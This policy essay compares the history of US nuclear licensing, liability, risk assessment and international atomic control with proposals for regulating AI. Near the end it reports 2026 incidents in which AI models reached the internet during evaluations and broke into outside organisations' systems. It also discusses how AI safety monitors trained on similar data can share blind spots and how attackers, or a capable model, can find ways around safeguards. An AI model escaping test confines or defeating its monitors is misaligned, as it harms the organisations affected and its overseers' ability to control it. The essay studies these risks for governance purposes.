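The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million from private insurers. It limited the industry's liability to the total of $560 million, which was 8% of the damage estimated in WASH-740. Walker and Wellock write that Anderson chose the $500 million "rather arbitrarily", to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque. Congress could vote more money after an accident, but victims had no right to it. Although the Act guaranteed victims some compensation, which they might not have got by suing a bankrupt utility, its main purpose was to get reactors built.

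In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update of WASH-740. The new estimate was much worse, at 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, because reactors had grown and held more fission products. The AEC did not release it until 1973. For years, critics of nuclear power could cite an estimated death toll, while its defenders had only an opinion about how unlikely such an accident was.

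### Design-basis accidents and a nine-inch core

Regulators in the 1960s could license a reactor without estimating how likely an accident was. They identified the worst accidents they considered credible, called design-basis accidents, and required each plant to withstand them. For a water-cooled reactor, the standard case was a break in one of the largest cooling pipes. The plant needed an emergency system to flood the core, and a containment building in case that system failed. Engineers call these layers of protection defence in depth.

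The layers of defence turned out to depend on each other. Containment had been the independent last defence until 1967, when an AEC task force concluded that in the large reactors utilities were ordering, molten fuel might break through it if emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on a cooling system that engineers had hardly tested. The new plants were to produce 800 to 1,100 megawatts of electricity, and nobody had much experience of running one above 200.

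In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. Steam pressure held the water back, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break that had caused the emergency. The test showed that the methods for predicting such accidents were unreliable, but the model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to show that emergency cooling would fail. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it hurried out interim rules. When it finally held hearings, they took 135 days and revealed that its own experts disagreed about those rules. The AEC had also been moving money from safety research on existing reactors to the fast breeder, which it was keen to develop.

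By then many people had lost confidence in the AEC, which promoted the industry it regulated. Congress split the agency in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975. President Nixon had asked for a new agency partly to speed up licensing. Congress had rejected a split in the 1950s, mainly because so few qualified people were available to staff a separate regulator.

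### How probabilistic risk assessment works

A list of credible accidents doesn't show which is most likely, or whether another safety system is worth its cost. Regulators couldn't answer these questions from experience alone either. They would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a serious accident to be 95% confident that a reactor has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of one each year.

Probabilistic risk assessment avoids this problem by building the estimate from smaller events that happen often enough for their rates to be measured. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electricity, and draws a tree that branches each time a safety system works or fails. A second diagram, called a fault tree, traces each system's failure back to the pumps, valves and switches that could cause it. Engineers can look up the failure rates of these parts.

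Suppose the initiating event happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Two safety systems can each prevent damage to the core, and each fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, the frequency of core damage is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire in a room that holds the cables for both. Each system still fails once in 100 demands, but now they fail together once in 1,000:

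0.1 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00011 a year, or about 1 in 10,000

The shared cause makes core damage about ten times as likely. For a hundred such reactors running for forty years, it raises the expected number of accidents from 0.04 to about 0.4. Buying more reliable pumps would hardly help, because almost all the risk comes from the shared cause.

The analyst repeats this for every initiating event and adds the results. The total leaves out any accident sequence that nobody has thought of, and each omission makes the plant look safer than it is.

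### The Rasmussen report, a candle and a stuck valve

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to do such a calculation for American reactors. According to an NRC timeline, the resulting study, WASH-1400, was the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. The final version came out in October 1975.

| Study | Worst case considered | Estimated chance per reactor per year |
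|---|---|---|
| WASH-740 (1957) | 3,400 deaths, $7 billion in damage | About 1 in a million, from a poll of experts |
| Update (1965) | 45,000 deaths, $17 billion | Not calculated |
| WASH-1400 (1975) | 3,300 early deaths, $14 billion | About 1 in a billion, calculated |

WASH-1400, a study begun by the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, but expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none. Its summary stated that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. That comparison counted only people who would die soon after an accident, which a footnote described as treating nuclear and other accidents consistently. It therefore left out deaths from radiation-induced cancers that appear years later, which could be the larger part of the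 toll.

A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed Rasmussen's study at the NRC's request. It reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. However, the group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and thought Rasmussen had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

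Two accidents showed what such a calculation can miss. In March 1975, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. Engineers had installed duplicate safety systems so that one would still work if the other failed, but a single fire could reach the cables of both. The fire was a shared cause of failure like the one in the worked example, and an analyst who assumed that the two systems would fail independently would have underestimated the risk by a large factor.

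On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out of the reactor. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on accidents in which large pipes broke. A fault tree built only from equipment records would have included pump failures but missed the possibility that operators would turn off working pumps. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had passed the information on.

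The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, less than 20 curies escaped. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that could be attributed to the accident. This is good evidence for defence in depth, which protected people from a sequence of events that nobody had planned for.

The accident also improved the standing of Rasmussen's method, because his team had warned that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than large broken pipes. But it cast some doubt on his numbers. American power reactors had run for 400 to 500 reactor-years by then. If the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there was only about a 2% chance that one would have happened already. One accident can't prove his numbers wrong, but it fits Lewis's complaint about understated uncertainty.

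### How safe is safe enough

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended that the NRC state the level of safety it was aiming for. In 1986 the NRC adopted two goals. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be no greater than the risk from generating electricity by competing means.

The NRC then set numerical limits, under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance each year of dying in an accident, so a reactor could add at most 1 in 2 million a year. The cancer limit was roughly 1 in 500,000 a year.

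These numbers had limited legal force. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the commissioners that the policy was not a regulation, although it influenced decisions such as when to make owners modify existing plants. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, the goals described how safe plants should be on average, not what each plant had to achieve. Every reactor then running had received its construction permit before the goals existed.

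The NRC also did not put the calculations above its engineers' judgment. Its estimates of the chance of a core melting could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. In 1997, the commissioners required a new Westinghouse design to include a water spray in the containment, even though the risk assessment showed the plant was safe enough without it. *Book Review*, a LessWrong review of Wellock's *Safe Enough?*, credits better quantification with much of the gradual improvement in nuclear safety. That seems right, but this quantification took decades of operating data and several research programmes, and it supplemented older methods.

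### Asking AI developers to prove safety

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI developers should have to prove that the risk of a catastrophe is below a preset number, as he says nuclear operators must. This oversimplifies how the United States licensed its reactors, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) accepted judgement where it lacked proof. In 1956 the chairman of its expert committee told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

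Russell's proposal doesn't depend on the history, but he would still need a way to choose the risk limit. The NRC set its limits at 0.1% of risks that people already faced. Ord has elsewhere estimated the chance of human extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million a year, so the same method would give a limit of 1 in a billion a year. No developer could show today that it meets that limit, and no regulator could check.

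Other proposals would have developers argue that their systems are safe, and leave room for judgement about the evidence. Hatz describes the "affirmative safety" that Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024, under which developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set beforehand. They would do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough both to develop (including training) and to deploy.

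Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, argue that deep learning systems are too opaque for anyone to audit directly against a rule. They still want an expert agency like those that oversee aviation and nuclear power. Their list of what it would need includes licences, compulsory disclosure of training data, power to intervene quickly, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. They aim to contain the risks of today's models while researchers work on designs that could be proved safe.

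The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and to pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has written rules and a procedure for reviewing models. According to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, advanced systems would then need federal approval before anyone could deploy them. It gives the bill long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. (The report has the sponsors unveiling the bill on 23 September, while MeriTalk has Sanders introducing it on the 3rd.)

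A company that broke the ban would face dissolution, and a person would face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar liken these penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If anything, the comparison understates the nuclear penalties, because federal law since 2004 has set a minimum of 25 years in prison for making an atomic weapon without authority.

Their definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem than the penalties. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. That might include models already on sale, depending on which humans and tasks the agency chose. A prosecutor in a nuclear case has to show that someone made a bomb, and a bomb is much easier to define than superintelligence.

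The bill avoids the AEC's main mistake, because the new agency would have no duty to promote AI. The agency would also have a board of independent experts, but Sanders and Casar's summary includes no commitment to publish the board's advice. It should include one, because when the AEC's experts gave good advice about the Detroit reactor in 1956, the commissioners kept it secret, which made it easier to ignore.

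### What a general model's application would leave out

Each part of a reactor's safety analysis relies on something an AI developer would have trouble supplying. A power reactor has one purpose, to make heat at a controlled rate. Nearly every serious accident involves failing to cool the fuel or to contain what escapes from it, so engineers can work backwards from those two failures. A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose and no agreed list of ways to fail. Helping to design a pathogen, breaking into a hospital's computers and misleading the people who supervise it have little in common, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

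The developer would also need failure rates, but its model and safeguards would change so often that old records would soon be out of date. A reactor valve usually fails by chance, whereas people who attack AI systems look for the one situation in which a safeguard will fail, and a capable model might do the same. A safeguard that blocks 99% of ordinary harmful requests may block none from someone who has found a way around it. Rasmussen's team had the same difficulty with sabotage and left it out because they had no way to estimate its probability. An AI safety case that left out deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards would omit much of the danger.

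Shared causes of failure may also be more common in AI. Suppose a company uses two other models to watch for dangerous behaviour, and each misses one case in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same case about once in 10,000. If the company trained both on similar data, they may miss nearly the same cases, and the second would add almost no protection. The company can measure the overlap by testing both models on the same examples, and a regulator could require that test.

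Reactors and general AI models also differ in their context of use. An NRC licence covers one plant on one site with trained operators, but users decide much of what a general model is for, so the developer's safety case cannot cover much of what happens when the model is used. *Safety cases for frontier AI* applies to the companies that develop frontier models and excludes those that build products with them.

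Supporters of affirmative safety can reasonably reply that a regulator can put the burden of proof on developers before anyone knows how to meet it. If a company can't show that its system is safe enough, that is a reason to wait, and the company has a strong incentive to pay for the missing research. Under the present arrangement, outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, although the company knows more about it than they do.

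Nuclear history supports only part of this reply. The AEC put the burden of proof on applicants from the beginning, when it had no general standards for reactor design and judged each plant separately. This produced a great deal of safety research. But the AEC also wanted reactors built, so when an applicant could not meet that burden in 1956, the agency issued a conditional permit and hoped the answers would come. An AI agency under pressure to keep ahead of China could easily do the same. If it instead insisted on proof that nobody can supply, the requirement would amount to a ban. Sanders and Casar openly want a ban on superintelligence, but a legislator who wants AI developed more carefully should ask what evidence the agency could accept now.

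A developer can prove some narrow claims, such as that a model fails at an easy step of a dangerous task, that its weights are well protected, or that a shutdown procedure works when the model is running at full scale. Proving these claims would not produce a numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe, but an agency could refuse a licence to a developer that couldn't prove them.

If AI regulators copied the two-step reactor licence, treating training as construction and release as operation, approval for training would have to include conditions for testing. A model can act as soon as a company begins to test it, whereas a half-built reactor contains no working chain reaction. MeriTalk lists incidents from 2026 in which Anthropic's models reached the internet during evaluations and got into the systems of three organisations, and in which a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake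 in a test set-up. These incidents happened before any release that a licence would have covered. Approval for training should also come before the company has spent most of the money, since the AEC would have found it very hard to refuse an operating licence for a finished plant.

### Insurance for AI disasters

Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that the United States adapt nuclear liability law to AI. Only the developer of a frontier model would be liable for a catastrophe, even if nobody could prove negligence. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would have a reason to inspect the developer, model the risks and lobby for stricter rules.

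Compulsory insurance addresses a weakness of ordinary liability. A company worth $10 billion has little financial reason to care whether it causes $20 billion of damage or $200 billion, because either would bankrupt it. An insurer that charges more for dangerous practices gives the company a financial reason to avoid them before an accident happens.

The liability limit is harder to justify for AI. Congress gave the nuclear industry one to get reactors that companies said they would not build or run without it. AI companies have released their models without one, so a government that offered it would get little in return. Anderson also set his limit with no reliable estimate of the possible damage. Congress has since raised the total to around $16 billion, mostly by making every reactor owner pay into a shared fund after an accident at any plant. This gives owners a reason to worry about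 each other's safety, and it may be the best part of the system to copy. The fund has never faced a disaster on the scale WASH-740 described, and Three Mile Island cost the insurers only about $71 million.

Causation would also be harder to prove for AI. Investigators can measure radiation from a damaged reactor and trace it to its source, but if a terrorist got part of a plan from an AI model, part from a textbook and part from an accomplice, a court would struggle to decide what the developer owed.

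### Did licensing stifle nuclear power?

Opponents of AI licensing often point out that US utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, and they blame the regulators. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, applied for a construction permit in 1956 and received an operating licence in 1960. The owners of Seabrook, in New Hampshire, applied in 1973 and received theirs in 1990. Yankee Rowe cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, or $223 per kilowatt. Seabrook cost over $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, or more than $5,200 per kilowatt. General prices rose by a factor of about 4.4 between 1960 and 1990, so the real cost per kilowatt went up roughly fivefold.

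Delay alone was expensive, because a utility that borrows at 10% a year owes nearly twice as much after seven years. Owners also had to rebuild parts of unfinished plants when the rules changed, as they did after Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island. In the early 1990s Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman, said the agency had contributed to rising operating costs and might have imposed some that safety didn't justify. As a regulator, he had no obvious motive to exaggerate this. When utilities burned coal instead, the smoke killed people, and regulators did not count those deaths when deciding whether to license a reactor.

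But there were several other causes. The early prices were misleadingly low. General Electric expected to lose money when it sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, or $128 per kilowatt, and General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts. Prices later rose partly because customers started to pay the real cost. Utilities also ordered much larger plants before they had run medium-sized ones. They did the same with coal plants, which were not subject to nuclear regulation, and one executive complained that his huge new coal stations did not run like the old ones either.

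Demand for electricity then grew far more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s made it expensive to finance projects that took ten years to build. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors well before the accident at Three Mile Island. Local politics also mattered. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the utility finished a reactor but agreed never to run it commercially, after New York State refused to help plan an evacuation.

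Studies suggest that the way companies managed construction also raised costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect costs, such as engineering services and site supervision, caused 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation contributed to these indirect costs, because some of the engineers were redesigning plants to meet new rules. But late rule changes are hard to blame for the delays and overruns at the Vogtle reactors in Georgia. The NRC approved their construction and operation together in 2012, under a procedure meant to prevent the kind of delays earlier plants had, yet they still finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

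Licensing probably did make nuclear power considerably more expensive, mainly when rules changed during construction, but slow demand and poor management would have stopped many of the plants anyway. An AI regulator could avoid part of the damage by setting the requirements for a model before its training starts, and changing them for that model only if a serious new danger emerges. Some of the damage would remain, because a delay takes up a far larger share of an AI model's useful life than of a power station's.

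### Reforming the nuclear regulator

The American government has accepted much of the complaint about nuclear licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to work more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and a complete revision of the NRC's rules. The order also directed the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

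AI companies' need for electricity is one reason for the hurry. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that governments are undermining nuclear regulation to serve AI. This concern is plausible, because the 1956 permit also went to an applicant whose project the government considered too important to delay. A deadline can help an agency organise its work better, but it can also lead staff to approve a design before they have had time to find its problems.

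*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, published by the Energy Innovation Reform Project in July 2026, finds that the reforms are producing real gains in efficiency, but warns that further changes could damage the NRC's independence and the public's confidence in it. Although faster paperwork is easy to measure within a year, any loss of safety might not show up for decades, because serious accidents are rare even at badly run plants.

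Its recommendations include lower licensing fees and more staff. The AEC's experience suggests that staffing matters at least as much as procedure. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50% while the caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit review went from about a year to over 18 months, and the industry blamed excessive caution. An agency that licensed AI would compete with AI companies for the few people able to judge a safety case, and would need to hire them before the first applications arrived.

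## International control of atomic energy, and an "IAEA for AI"

A licence binds only developers in the country that issues it, so strict national regulation may push the most dangerous work to another country. Bohr saw the same problem with the bomb a year before anyone had built one. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on international control while the three countries were still allies. In a July memorandum to Roosevelt, described in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr warned of an arms race and asked for a full exchange of information, but did not explain how control would work. He left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but in September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked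 nothing to the Russians.

After Hiroshima the idea quickly became respectable. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the State Department needed a plan to present to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee gave the work to five consultants, who finished in under eight weeks. They were Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company.

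### A mine as a warning

Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946) first tried to design an inspection system, but decided that inspection alone could not work. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* explains that power and bombs need mostly the same mines, plants and reactors, so inspectors would have to judge what each country meant to do with them. It cites an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would check people as well as meters. Few able scientists would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and would not know to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

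So they looked for a way to make inspection easier, and found one in uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. They classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235, or building the weapon. They classed work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power stations as safe.

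An international Atomic Development Authority would own and run everything dangerous, including uranium mines and all research on bombs. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence. Only the Authority could lawfully open a uranium mine, so discovering anyone else's would be a "red light", and nobody would have to prove what it was for. The Authority's staff would be hard to fool because they would be developing the technology themselves.

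The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that, if a country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have their own. The handover would come in stages, starting with uranium and ending with weapons, and the United States could decide later when to stop making bombs.

The plan relied on a technical mistake. The licensed power stations would burn "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope that supposedly made it useless for bombs unless someone went to great trouble to remove it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Groves and other critics attacked this idea at once, and that it has not held up. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run nearly every power reactor in the world. The consultants also thought people might never reproduce the sun's fusion on earth, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. That error mattered less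 to the plan because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and wrote his own version.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
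|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Nations keep them but may not make bombs |
| American bombs | Given up at a late, unspecified stage | Given up once controls and penalties work | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Early warning, so that other countries can respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own laws; veto kept |

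According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch wanted punishment to be "immediate, swift, and sure". In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that no great power be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules were.

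Zaidi and Dafoe argue that Baruch tilted the plan against the Soviet Union by putting a survey of its uranium first. The United States could have learned where the Soviet mines were and then walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing. But Baruch gets too much of the blame, because the consultants had also put the uranium survey first and bombs last. He was also more sceptical than they were about denatured fuel.

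Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs first. His government had good reasons to fear the American sequence. Inspectors could have found targets for American bombers, and Stalin did not want foreigners travelling around the country. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned that the Authority would in practice probably be American. Stalin had also been fully committed to building his own bomb since August 1945. Soviet documents from the talks, collected in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable.

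In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected to stay ahead for years. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. They think better policymaking would probably not have helped unless relations between the two countries had been very different.

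Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz summarises, put more weight on fairness. They conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to that country's rivals. If they are right, a fairer offer might have had a chance in 1946, although Stalin's commitment to building his own bomb suggests otherwise.

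They contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. These conditions explain why Washington and Moscow agreed, but not why so many other countries signed a treaty that let only five states have nuclear weapons. In return, those countries got access to civilian technology, a promise of eventual disarmament and, in some cases, an ally's protection. A country that is ahead in AI might be able to get others to accept unequal terms by offering similar benefits.

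### What the IAEA counts

The 2026 LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* says the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and calls the International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, "much weaker". The agency grew out of Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, which proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international bank for peaceful use. Molotov reasonably objected that power reactors would spread the means of making bombs, but the Soviet Union later joined the negotiations.

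The bank never amounted to much, and the IAEA does not own the world's mines or power reactors. It helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. At first it could check only projects it had assisted or those that governments asked it to check. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

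Safeguards resemble a bank audit. Plant operators report what they hold, and inspectors count items, measure samples and check seals and cameras. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA judges the result against a "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, compared with about 6 in the Nagasaki bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within about a month, because a well-prepared country could turn it into a weapon in that time.

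Counting is fairly easy at most power stations, where the plutonium stays inside large, numbered fuel assemblies. It is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors would need an error of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03%, to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms with a 5% chance of a false alarm. They cannot get that precision from an annual balance, so they also take stock more often and rely on cameras and seals.

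Undeclared sites have caused more trouble. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had secretly enriched uranium by the electromagnetic method used at Oak Ridge, while the IAEA was routinely checking the material Iraq had declared. Under the 1946 plan, any Iraqi enrichment plant would have been illegal. The treaty allows a country to enrich uranium if it declares the plant and keeps the product out of weapons, so a plant's existence is much weaker evidence of a violation.

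In North Korea, inspectors did catch a discrepancy in 1992, when their plutonium samples did not match the government's account of how much it had made. But the IAEA can only report such a case to the Security Council, where China was reluctant to support strong measures. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Baruch's worry about the veto was better founded for small countries with a powerful ally than for the Soviet Union.

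### The call for an AI equivalent

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. The agency could inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies released the results. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also suggested the IAEA as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

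OpenAI's version would be stronger than the IAEA, which cannot stop a country from running a declared power reactor that the agency considers unsafe. Control over AI releases is closer to the powers that the 1946 plan proposed for its Authority, and governments refused to grant those powers.

Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, reports that Xi Jinping wants AI to be "always under human control" and that Beijing has inaugurated a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation aimed at the Global South. Guterres has urged talks on a global safety framework. An organisation founded by Beijing will have trouble winning Washington's trust, for much the same reason that Skobeltsyn distrusted an Authority he expected to be American.

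### Chips as uranium

An AI inspectorate would need something to count, and in many proposals it would count advanced computing chips, because they are physical objects and come from a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues argued for this in 2024, but acknowledged that the comparison with uranium has limits.

Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Large data centres are easier to find, since they use a lot of electricity, but finding one reveals little because thousands of companies have lawful reasons to run them. Under the 1946 plan, a secret uranium mine would have been a warning because only the Authority could lawfully have dug one. A treaty could make unlicensed computing a similar warning only by banning it above a limit so high that nobody would pass it by accident.

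The supply chain makes advanced chips easier to control than uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Uranium never had such a bottleneck, although Groves wrongly believed that the Soviet Union lacked good ore and could not quickly exploit poor ore. Relying on China's present weakness in chips could be a similar mistake. AI Frontiers predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up and cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

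Efficiency gains are a bigger problem. A leading chip from 2023 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so about 3,200 of them would take 90 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, two years later about 400 chips could train a model to the same performance in the same 90 days.

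The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen too, but far more slowly. In 1995, fifty years after Nagasaki, critics of the IAEA argued that a skilled designer could make a small bomb with about 1 kilogram, an eighth of the agency's "significant quantity". An AI agency would have to keep lowering its equivalent threshold, and each cut would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection.

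The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for trained models. The formula for unaccounted material can reveal a theft because stolen plutonium is no longer in the store. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an audit finds nothing missing. Running the copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Controls on chips can therefore delay the creation of a dangerous model, but they are much less effective once its weights have leaked.

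### Checking what chips are doing

Mauricio Baker studied the history of nuclear arms control in 2023 and concluded that AI verification might be no harder than problems inspectors had already managed, provided that it focused on chips and the methods were developed early. The same year, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with what the developer had declared. If a country used 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. They would miss any chips the country never registered, as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret plants.

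Newer work relies less on any single method. In 2025 Baker and several colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledged that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested. Another AI Frontiers article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the main AI companies without waiting for these technologies.

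Auditors with that much access could also learn a rival's secrets, which was the difficulty in 1946. The best argument for research on special chips is that they might reduce this problem by confirming, without revealing the model, that a developer had followed a rule. But either China would have to trust chips that American companies had designed, or both sides would need a device that each could take apart and examine.

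AI Frontiers objects to the whole approach. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. It also argues that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, so there is no obvious threshold for a treaty to set. It favors building on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel.

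This argument is strong against trying to stop AI from spreading, but weaker against an agreement among the few countries that can train the largest models, which would be closer to arms control than to non-proliferation. Aviation standards work partly because no airline gains from a crash, but a government that believes it is in an AI race could gain from breaking a safety rule. Even arms control would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from extra bombs once it can retaliate after any attack, and they see no comparable plateau in the benefits of AI.

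Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) would deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening attacks, from cyberattacks to the bombing of data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The main objection is that neither side could tell when to strike. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but under this scheme a government would have to act beforehand, on guesses about someone else's research. A nervous government might attack an ordinary project. Attacks can also lead a country to continue its work in secret. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then greatly expanded its secret enrichment programme.

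### Would it take an AI Hiroshima?

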